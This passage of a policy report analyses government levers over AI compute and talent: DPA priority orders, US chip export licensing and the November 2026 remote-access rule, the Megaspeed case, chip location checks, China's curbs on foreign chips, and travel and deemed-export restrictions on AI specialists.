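Long contracts would be the first obstacle to priority orders. Cloud companies have promised much of their capacity for years ahead to tenants such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so an order for a large cluster would probably take chips from a tenant who was using them and might be unable to recover the loss. If developers expected this to happen often, they might buy more chips of their own or rent in countries where the American government could not displace them so easily.

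Many chips are also poor substitutes for one another. Google's accelerators need different software from Nvidia's, and a laboratory that had built its systems around one kind could take months to move to the other. Training works best on chips with very fast links between them, so 10,000 chips in each of ten cities are less useful for a single run than 100,000 in one building.

Some data centre sites have no power. If the government sent accelerators to one that was still waiting for electrical transformers, it would repeat the wartime mistake of supplying steel to shipyards that had no valves. Officials would therefore have to coordinate priorities for chips, electrical equipment and electricity across at least two departments.

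An allocation would also require information that the federal government does not routinely collect. Since Trump rescinded Biden's reporting requirements, no federal rule has required operators to report their large clusters. The Controlled Materials Plan took eight months to go from announcement to full operation, partly because experienced staff were hard to find. If the world's AI compute kept growing 3.3 times a year, it would more than double in that time, so officials would need to update their estimate of supply continually.

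### Pooling compute for a national project

The most extreme allocation would give a single project most of the country's AI compute. Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that such a project could assemble 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 and use them for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 500 times the largest run when they wrote.

They approached the estimate in two ways. At its peak, the Apollo programme that put people on the moon cost about 0.8% of American economic output, which today would be $244 billion a year. Three years of spending at that rate would buy enough hardware for a run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Berg and Ho also projected Nvidia's sales to American companies and assumed that the project would receive most of those chips, which gave the figure of 27 million. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8 bits, and 100 days is 8.64 million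 seconds, so at 40% utilisation the total is

27 million × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁹.

Berg and Ho think the project could put the growth of training runs about two years ahead of schedule. Roughly half of that gain would come from pooling compute, which would give the largest project four or five times as much as it would otherwise have. This part of the gain requires no new factories or power stations, but it assumes that the government could overcome the problems of contracts and incompatible chips. The estimate leaves out the effect of the project's demand on chip prices, and Berg and Ho warn that a war over Taiwan might both prompt such a project and cut off its supply of chips.

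The estimate of 27 million chips now looks low. If the world's running stock of chips kept growing 3.3 times a year from 16 million at the end of 2025, it would reach about 174 million by the end of 2027. American companies own most of that stock, so if growth stays near that rate, the United States could pool several times as many chips as Berg and Ho expected.

The power estimate also looks low. Berg and Ho assume that a server with eight H100s needs 10,200 watts, plus 10% for cooling and other overheads. At that rate, 27 million H100s would need 38 gigawatts. They reach 7.4 gigawatts by assuming that chips become 40% more energy-efficient every year and run at 40% utilisation. But a chip that achieves 40% of its peak speed usually draws far more than 40% of its peak power. Epoch AI's later count implies that the accelerators already sold, which amounted to fewer than 27 million H100-equivalents,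 would draw more than 10 gigawatts before cooling. Berg and Ho's conclusion that power would not limit the project before chips did is therefore doubtful, at least if the project put all its chips in one place.

They plausibly suggest that the government could use the DPA to give the project's power equipment priority, much as the original Manhattan Project used the AAA rating. They also say the Act lets the government requisition power generation, but Congress let the DPA's requisition powers lapse in the 1950s. Under the current Act, the government would have to use rated orders or allocate electricity.

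### First claim for domestic buyers

A less drastic policy would leave the chips with private companies but give domestic buyers priority. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the government can already use the Defense Production Act to make manufacturers serve federal or domestic customers before foreign ones. *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) proposes the government itself as the buyer, using priority orders to acquire accelerators for a publicly owned cloud.

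A priority order would get the public cloud its chips sooner but would not pay for them. Dodge estimated that the several hundred million dollars in the government's DPA fund would buy thousands of H100s, a tiny fraction of what OpenAI alone rents. He acknowledged that even this purchase could displace important private buyers, citing a government report's example of makers of lifesaving medical equipment.

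In 2025 some members of Congress tried to give all American buyers first claim on chips. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to certify, before selling advanced AI chips to China and certain other countries, that American customers had had the chance to buy them. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill that October, but the final law left it out. Microsoft, which buys large numbers of accelerators, supported the measure. Nvidia opposed it and said that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones. If that is true, the requirement would have done little for American buyers and mainly added paperwork and delay for Nvidia.

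The effect of such a rule depends on domestic demand. Suppose a chipmaker has 100 units to sell and foreign customers want 30. If American orders total 90, the rule guarantees Americans all 90 and leaves 10 for export. If American orders total 120, exports stop and American buyers are still 20 short. Every American order then has the same priority, as almost every war contract did under A-1, and the rule provides no basis for deciding whether a start-up, a hospital or the largest cloud company should go without.

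## Licensing chips and remote computing power across borders

An export licence requirement keeps some buyers from getting chips at all, while a priority order only decides who gets them first. The United States has used licensing to control compute far more than priority orders or allocation, and has changed its rules every year since 2022.

US export licensing applies to chips made at TSMC's plants in Taiwan, where American priority orders have no force. The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology or tools, as all leading AI chips do. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that issues the licences, announces how it will judge applications. It normally refuses them under a presumption of denial and grants them under a presumption of approval, while case-by-case review leaves the outcome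 open.

### From letters to a worldwide rule

The controls on AI chips began with "is-informed" letters. On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send its A100 and H100 accelerators to China or Russia, and AMD received a similar letter about its best chip.

On 7 October 2022 BIS followed the letters with a general rule. A chip needed a licence for China if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia cut the link speed to 400, left the processor as fast as before, and sold the result in China as the A800. The A800 needed no licence because it reached only the TPP limit.

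The next version, in October 2023, dropped the link speed criterion. It added a limit on performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area) to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains. BIS had also seen Chinese companies obtain chips through third countries, so it extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), and to the subsidiaries of Chinese companies anywhere.

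Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, just below one of the new thresholds of 2,400. It had large, fast memory, which matters more than raw speed for answering users' questions. In April 2025 the government informed Nvidia by letter that the H20 also required a licence. By August the government had agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue.

The controls also had a gap at chip factories. In late 2024, analysts found processors made by TSMC inside a Huawei accelerator. Huawei could not lawfully order them and had apparently obtained them through another company. BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which required manufacturers to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted data centre chip unless they could show otherwise, for instance because BIS had approved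 the designer.

The AI Diffusion Rule, published the day before, tried to close the route through third countries by requiring licences worldwide, with exemptions for 18 allies. Exports to most other countries would be approved up to a national cap, and exports to the most sensitive countries would normally be refused, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). A buyer outside the most sensitive countries could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The rule would have restricted sales even to friendly countries such as India, Poland and Switzerland to stop a small number of dishonest buyers. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, saying it burdened American companies and offended countries that were not exempt.

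The administration had no replacement ready. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but could apparently rent them in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips. BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed a licence to receive chips, but did not mention renting.

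### The opening for H200 sales

The administration meanwhile relaxed its controls on direct sales to China. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100 and more than three times the 2022 limit. A January 2026 rule moved such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and the government introduced a tariff on chips with the same performance at about the same time, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains.

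Under the rule set out in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to American users, so Nvidia would have to supply 400,000 H200s in the United States before it could send 200,000 to China. The exports may not use factory capacity that would otherwise make equal or better chips for Americans, and Chinese buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must also test the product.

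Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, 2026). Nvidia had consulted Alibaba and ByteDance about the proposed licence requirements, according to Seattle Chinese Times' *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (2026), but nobody outside the government knows whether their advice affected the result.

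By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, but none had shipped. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tencent's share was 150,000. If all the chips were H200s, the total would equal about half of OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025.

### How the November 2026 rule works

The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with rented compute. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives covered companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or one of 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran.

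At its peak an H100 performs 989.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so

TPP = 989.5 × 16 = 15,832,

and 12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 757.96.

A data centre can therefore rent 757 H100s to covered companies without reaching the limit, but 758 would exceed it by 656 TPP. The National Law Review's figures for other hardware are:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
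| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The limit applies to what covered companies can use, whatever the size of the site, and it counts linked data centres that share resources and workloads as one system. If a Chinese company rented 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Indonesia and ran them as a single cluster, the two sites together would exceed the limit. The company could apparently still rent 700 from each of 20 unconnected operators, which would not help it much to train one large model but would be enough to serve a great many users.

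A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which in export law includes awareness of a high probability. In practice, a company that sells servers to a foreign data centre has to take these steps:

1. **Get the data centre's customer checks.** These must show whether covered persons own or control any customer, directly or indirectly. The supplier must be able to give the information to BIS.
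2. **Look behind the customers.** A Singaporean tenant that trains a model for a Chinese company counts as providing access to that company.
3. **Resolve any refusal.** If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use.
4. **Apply or give notice.** Above the limit, the supplier applies for a licence, which BIS reviews case by case. Below it, the supplier warns the data centre that it will need a licence itself if its use of the chips later changes.

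Operators that provided this much access before the rule must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions. The Legal 500 points out that the rule does not specify what happens to operators that apply in time but are still waiting for a decision on that date.

The rule also requires a licence for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. American companies' data centres there are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. These must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity (National Law Review, 2026). The reports will gradually give BIS a compulsory register of new American-owned chips in the five countries. But an American operator still needs a licence if it rents covered companies more computing power than the limit.

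### Gaps in the new rule

The rule does not apply to data centres inside the United States, because chips there have never been exported. A Chinese company might therefore be able to rent computing power in Texas that it could not rent in Malaysia. BIS may be less concerned about the Texas site because American officials can inspect it, but a model trained there would be just as capable.

Another exemption covers chips that run only commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. Social media and retail companies would otherwise need licences for a large amount of ordinary business. The same chips can train a language model, though, so BIS will have to rely on the reports it receives or find a way to check what the chips are running.

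BIS also asserts that its 2023 rule already applied to some rentals. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that, on this reading, a supplier has needed a licence since 2023 if a covered company would use more than half of a data centre's computing power. An operator with 1,000 H100s that rented 600 to a Chinese company would be below the new limit but over the 50% threshold. BIS wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves, although many had thought renting was lawful.

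They had good reason to think so, given the Commerce Department's earlier opinions on remote use. BIS had also supported a bill that would give it authority over such access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The House passed that bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. The new rule is easier to defend than the letter to Anthropic because it mostly attaches conditions to hardware shipments. It is hardest to defend when applied to an operator that takes on a Chinese tenant for chips it already has, which BIS classifies as a transfer within the country even though the chips don't move.

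### The Megaspeed case

Customer checks will be useful only if BIS acts on what they reveal, and it was slow to act in its best-known recent case. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, was diverting chips to China. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its internal no-sell list the next month, but the government did not impose restrictions for another 17 months.

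On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Suppliers therefore need a licence to send them anything covered by American export rules, and should expect a refusal. Less than four weeks earlier, *The New York Times* had reported that American intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive who was close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. China rejects the allegation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several senators had publicly criticised the Commerce Department's delay.

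Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation. One of the six other companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba, which called the listing a mistake and promised to challenge it, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the listing would barely affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's chips. BIS had left out a footnote that it normally uses to extend a listing to foreign-made goods, including those chips. BIS replied that other rules already covered advanced chips wherever they were made. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* largely supports BIS on advanced chips. Without the listing, Megaspeed's licence applications could still have been reviewed case by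 case, so the listing's presumption of denial makes a practical difference.

The wider record is less encouraging, as BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025. According to HeadTopics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe*, Reuters reported in June 2026 that the administration had held off listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid worsening relations with Beijing. Better information would not have solved that problem, because the companies had already been flagged.

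### Location checks and the defence bill

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed and had not knowingly diverted chips. He attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The November rule requires sellers to check their customers' customers, so if he is right, some smuggling happens one step beyond what a seller normally has to examine.

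Chips that report their own location could help with this. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if the answer arrives after *t* seconds, the chip can be no farther away than

*d* = 200,000 × *t* / 2 kilometres.

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is within 500 kilometres of it, far from China. A slow reply does not show where the chip is, because congestion could have delayed it, and a chip that is switched off does not reply. Timing replies also cannot identify who is renting the chip, so the method helps against smuggling but not remote access.

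In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed a mandate for such features, calling them "untested, and potentially infeasible" and warning that they might reduce trust in American chips (*SIA Statement on Chip Security Act*, 2026). On 30 November, three days before Huang's testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for government audits. It also created a board committee on export controls and the post of chief compliance officer. The timing suggests that Nvidia acted partly because a legal requirement had become likely, although its software may also have become ready.

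Congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to people familiar with the talks cited by Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The negotiators had not released the final text. The three bills are:

- **AI Overwatch Act.** It would block sales of chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad. The original House bill would only have given Congress 30 days to stop individual licences, as Kasanmascheff (2026) explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.
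- **Chip Security Act.** It would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- **Match Act.** It would restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China by companies such as ASML of the Netherlands. The administration would first negotiate with allies and then impose the controls on their companies. Servicing existing tools would require American permission.

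Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law. A statutory ban would prevent a president from suddenly changing the policy for Blackwell chips, as Trump did for the H200. The H200 is a generation older, so the ban Eastland describes would apparently leave its sales to case-by-case review.

### China's limits on foreign chips

China has been restricting the same trade from the buyer's side. Its measures began as requests and became stricter within a few months of 2025:

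1. **Questioning.** In July the internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained hidden means of tracking it or shutting it down. Nvidia denied that it did.
2. **Advice.** In August officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.
3. **Instructions to named companies.** In September the regulator told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China, according to the *Financial Times*.
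4. **A ban for some users.** In November Reuters reported that data centres with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide on more advanced projects individually.

These accounts come mostly from unnamed sources because Beijing did not publish the instructions. State-funded projects had little choice, since the government could withdraw their money without proving a violation in court. Private companies had more freedom, but few would ignore a regulator that their other business depends on.

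American location checks could strengthen China's case for limiting the use of American chips. China's regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking when it complained about the H20, and the Chip Security Act would make some form of monitoring compulsory. Chinese officials may keep a chip out of their country's data centres because of the same feature that reassures American officials about its use in Malaysia.

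### Arguments for and against licensing

The best argument for chip licensing is that a government can carry it out. Only a handful of large firms design the chips, make them and supply their memory, so officials have few companies to supervise. An inspector can count the accelerators in a building and compare their serial numbers with sales records.

There is also evidence that the licences restrict Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Chinese companies have also rented data centres abroad, which suggests that they could not easily get equivalent computing power at home, though some also needed capacity for foreign customers.

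Smuggling weakens the licences, but perhaps less than headlines suggest. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If the world's running stock was about 4.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, as Epoch AI's later count and growth rate imply, 140,000 chips were at most about 3% of it. That many chips would still be a lot for one developer, since 140,000 H100s in one cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks at 40% utilisation.

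Licensing also costs companies sales. Eastland reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in the three months to October 2026. But while TSMC's most advanced lines are full, Nvidia can sell much of the same capacity to other customers, so it loses less than the value of the missing Chinese orders. The loss would be larger if demand elsewhere fell. ASML faces a more immediate loss, because it expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, and it would bear part of the cost of an American policy.

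Huang's main objection is that a complete ban would speed up the development of Chinese chips. Controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei even when its chips are worse, and those purchases fund better ones. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, China set the goal of building a leading semiconductor industry by 2030 in a 2014 policy, eight years before the letters to Nvidia and AMD. In 2025 Beijing also discouraged purchases of the H20 when Washington was willing to allow them. Looser licences might therefore win back fewer customers than Huang expects, while the H200s that arrived would help Chinese developers immediately.

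## Restricting where AI specialists may travel and what they may work on

Chip licences do not stop engineers from taking what they know to another country. China has responded by controlling when some of its AI specialists may leave. The United States mostly lets specialists travel but limits which technology foreigners may see and which Chinese factories Americans may help. South Korea relies largely on contracts between technology companies and their most valuable staff. These controls do not assign anyone to a job or require anyone to stay in one.

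### China's move from advice to approval

China tightened its controls in about 18 months, mostly without publishing them:

| Step | Date | People affected | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to avoid the United States | March 2025 | Leading AI founders and researchers | Press reports |
| Duty to report travel plans | Some time before May 2026 | Some engineers at private companies | Unnamed sources |
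| Approval before foreign travel | Reported May 2026 | Selected founders, researchers and executives at private companies | Unnamed sources |
| Exit bans for technology violations | In force 15 September 2026 | Citizens who break export or technology rules | Published regulation |
| Approval for relatives | Reported late September 2026 | Spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives | Unnamed sources |

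The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* attributes the 2025 advice to fears of data leaks, technology theft and poaching. Neither the advice nor the duty to report travel plans banned people from leaving, but the reports gave officials a record of who was travelling and time to object.

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed permission to travel. Beijing had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies. The report, which The Straits Times carried as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, described extending them to private companies as unusual.

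Bloomberg's sources said that "government agencies" chose whom to restrict, but did not specify which agencies. The authorities reportedly consider each person's importance to the country, not only their seniority or employer. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* noted that there was no official guidance on which roles or skills would count. Judging people individually makes some sense because job titles are a poor guide to skill. But it also means that a young researcher can lose the freedom to travel by doing unusually good work, and cannot easily predict when that will happen.

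By late September, direct relatives of certain executives also needed approval to travel, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Officials had notified several people, but it was unclear whether the requirement applied to the families of everyone on the list. An executive whose spouse and children are in China has a strong reason to return, so restricting relatives' travel might let officials approve more business trips.

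### The exit-ban regulation

The rules of 15 September are easier to examine because the government published them, as State Council Order 841. Officials quoted in Xinhua's *三部门负责人就《国务院关于出境入境管理的规定》答记者问* (2026) said that some citizens had gone abroad in breach of the rules and illegally transferred technology. Article 4, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), gives three grounds for stopping a citizen from leaving:

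- The person has served administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally. Immigration authorities can then impose a ban of six months to three years.
- The person has broken the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests. A State Council department can impose a ban of the same length, starting from the person's return. A provincial government can also do so once a Chinese embassy or similar body has verified the facts.
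- The person has broken export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The commerce ministry or another State Council department can impose the ban.

Exit bans imposed on the technology ground have no stated time limit. The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* reported that the government had not issued implementing rules. Officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Technology cases could easily fall under that exception, so an engineer might first learn of a ban at the airport.

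Analysts disagree about how far the order goes. In Mondaq's *In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841* (2026), the Chinese law firm Han Kun argues that a ban on the technology ground requires an actual violation and that officials cannot ban someone merely for working in a certain job or company. *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), by the Japanese trade-control centre CISTEC, describes Article 4 as a clear legal basis for bans wherever there is a risk to national security, even without a breach of export rules. The order's wording supports Han Kun on the technology ground.

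This may not protect specialists much. China's Exit and Entry Administration Law of 2013 already lets State Council departments stop citizens from leaving if their departure may endanger national security and interests, even if they have committed no violation. The approval list that Bloomberg described covers people chosen for their importance, so the 2013 law is a more likely legal basis for it than Order 841.

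The State Council of China's regulation on technology trade, *中华人民共和国技术进出口管理条例* (2001), covers patents, technical services and the transfer of trade secrets. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's Export Control Law, *中华人民共和国出口管制法* (2020), applies when a Chinese citizen provides controlled items, including technical data, to a foreign person or organisation. An engineer could therefore break the law by explaining a controlled method to a foreign colleague.

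In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export-control list, including large language models, chip designs and computing clusters. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft would cover model weights and source code above certain performance levels. It would exempt open-source technology and published research, which matters because many Chinese developers release their weights. If the government adopts the list, AI engineers could face exit bans for more of their ordinary dealings with foreigners.

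China's internet regulator said the new border rules targeted people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Associated Press that officials define national security so broadly that people could easily lose the promised procedural protections, according to The Korea Times' *China can block citizens from leaving country over national security, tech violations* (2026). Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore was more cautious, saying outsiders would understand the reach of the rules only after seeing real cases, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

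### The founders of Manus

The best-known case in AI predates the order. Manus, which makes an AI agent, started in China in 2022 and soon moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta announced it was buying the company, for about $2 billion.

In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave China. The *Financial Times* reported this, citing three unnamed people. The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China* adds that neither founder had been charged.

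On 27 April the agency announced an order to cancel the sale. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* that the company was independent again on 1 September and that its founders would continue to run it. Whether the two can now travel is unclear.

Much of Manus was outside China and its buyer, Meta, was American, so barring the founders from leaving China gave Beijing leverage it did not have over the company's offices in Singapore. But Manus also had affiliates registered in China, and Meta had to consider the formal order, so nobody can tell how much the exit bans contributed. Exit bans may also work less well next time, because other founders living abroad now have a good reason to decline a meeting in Beijing.

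### Technology shared with foreigners in the United States

American export rules restrict what foreign specialists may learn, even if nobody leaves the country. If a company in California reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the rules treat this as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Lawyers call this a *deemed export*, and it can happen through a conversation, a shared file or a close look at a machine.

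An employer who wants to give a foreign engineer a new task has to work through these steps:

1. **Check whether the technology is controlled.** Published information and most basic university research are exempt, as are compiled programs that do not reveal their source code.
2. **Check the engineer's status.** American permanent residents and people with asylum do not count as foreign persons. A Chinese citizen who later became a permanent resident of Canada counts as Canadian.
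3. **Check whether that country needs a licence.** The same file may require one for a Chinese engineer but not for a British one.
4. **Get the licence or withhold the technology.** Employers must also certify on several kinds of work visa petition whether they need a licence.

The rule has restricted AI laboratories less than its wording suggests. When BIS tightened its chip rules in October 2023, it exempted deemed exports from the licence requirements for advanced computing technology, although older controls on some chip technology still applied. The Commerce Department also never enforced its January 2025 controls on model weights. Most foreign researchers could therefore build AI models without an export licence. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic briefly required one for the company's foreign staff.

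Mayer Brown warned on Mondaq that, if that letter is read broadly, foreign employees elsewhere in the industry could need licences to develop or maintain AI infrastructure. It suggested that BIS could instead publish the technical characteristics of the models that worried it. Employers would then know before hiring someone whether they needed a licence.

### Americans who work for Chinese chipmakers

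Since October 2022, another American rule has required US persons to get a licence before supporting the development or production of advanced chips at factories in China, even if the goods involved are not American. US persons include citizens, permanent residents and anyone physically in the United States. Support includes delivering or servicing equipment and helping someone else to do so.

The rule applies to factories that make any of these products:

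- processors of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better
- working memory with features of 18 nanometres or smaller
- flash memory with at least 128 layers

This rule does not cover training AI models, so an American who joined a Chinese developer to train models would not break it.

The *Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 Americans in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies at the time. They could seek a licence, leave their jobs or give up their American status. ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rule. A year later BIS exempted people working for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, so the restriction then applied mainly to those working for Chinese firms.

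Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese toolmaker AMEC after a long career in Silicon Valley, was an American citizen when the rule took effect. A later AMEC annual report listed him as Chinese. He may have had other reasons to change his citizenship, but the case shows how a government can lose a specialist by forcing him to choose between his citizenship and his work.

### South Korea's designated specialists

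South Korea's law on national high-tech strategic industries took effect in August 2022. It initially covered semiconductors, displays and batteries, so it is more relevant to the people who make memory for accelerators than to those who train models. A company that holds one of the listed technologies can seek special designation for the experts who handle it.

The company can then sign a contract with each expert that limits moves to foreign competitors, protects secrets and requires the expert to report a new employer. The expert must agree to these restrictions, and must also consent before the company can obtain records of their trips abroad through the industry ministry. Consent may mean little if refusing would harm someone's career, but unlike a secret exit ban, it at least ensures that the person knows about the restriction.

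Ordinary Korean contracts can have a similar effect. In 2024 a Seoul court stopped a former SK Hynix researcher from working for its American rival Micron, because he had promised not to join a competitor for two years after leaving. He faced a penalty of 10 million won (about $7,500) for each day he disobeyed. He had left SK Hynix in July 2022, so only about five months of the two years remained when the court ruled.

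### Effects on the supply of specialists

Even a short restriction can protect recent technical knowledge. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, then after two years the newest methods will need only an eighth as much. If a specialist could not join a foreign rival until then, the secrets they brought would be much less valuable. General skill does not go out of date so quickly, and neither an exit ban nor a contract stops someone from publishing or emailing what they know.

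Michigan's experience suggests that restrictions can both keep specialists and drive them away. In 1985 the state's legislators accidentally made contracts against joining a competitor enforceable. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that inventors there then changed employers less often than those in comparable states. But *Regional Disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) found that the change also led inventors to leave for states that did not enforce such contracts, especially inventors whose work had the most impact. China can stop the people on its list from leaving, but not those who emigrate before they become important enough to be on it.

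Bloomberg expected the Chinese restrictions to make ambitious engineers choose earlier between staying and going abroad, and Tom's Hardware thought they might discourage Chinese specialists overseas from returning. Both predictions are reasonable, but neither outlet had figures on departures or hiring. Suppose 100 researchers leave a country each year and 150 arrive, for a net gain of 50. A ban that stops 80 departures raises the gain to 70 if it also deters 60 arrivals, but lowers it to 30 if it deters 100. A government that counts only the departures it prevented will therefore overestimate the benefit.

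China may be less vulnerable than it once was to a fall in the number of researchers returning from abroad. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work, although the minority with foreign experience could still matter a great deal.

The United States depends more on foreign researchers. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* found that, among leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, slightly more had earned their undergraduate degrees in China than in the United States. Some have since become citizens or permanent residents, whom a strict deemed-export rule would not affect, but the rule could still remove many others from the laboratories it is meant to protect.

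Companies might respond by moving the work abroad. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2024) found that American multinationals hired about 0.4 extra employees abroad for each skilled-worker visa they failed to obtain. Export rules would make it harder to move work on controlled technology, because sending the technology to a foreign office can also require a licence.

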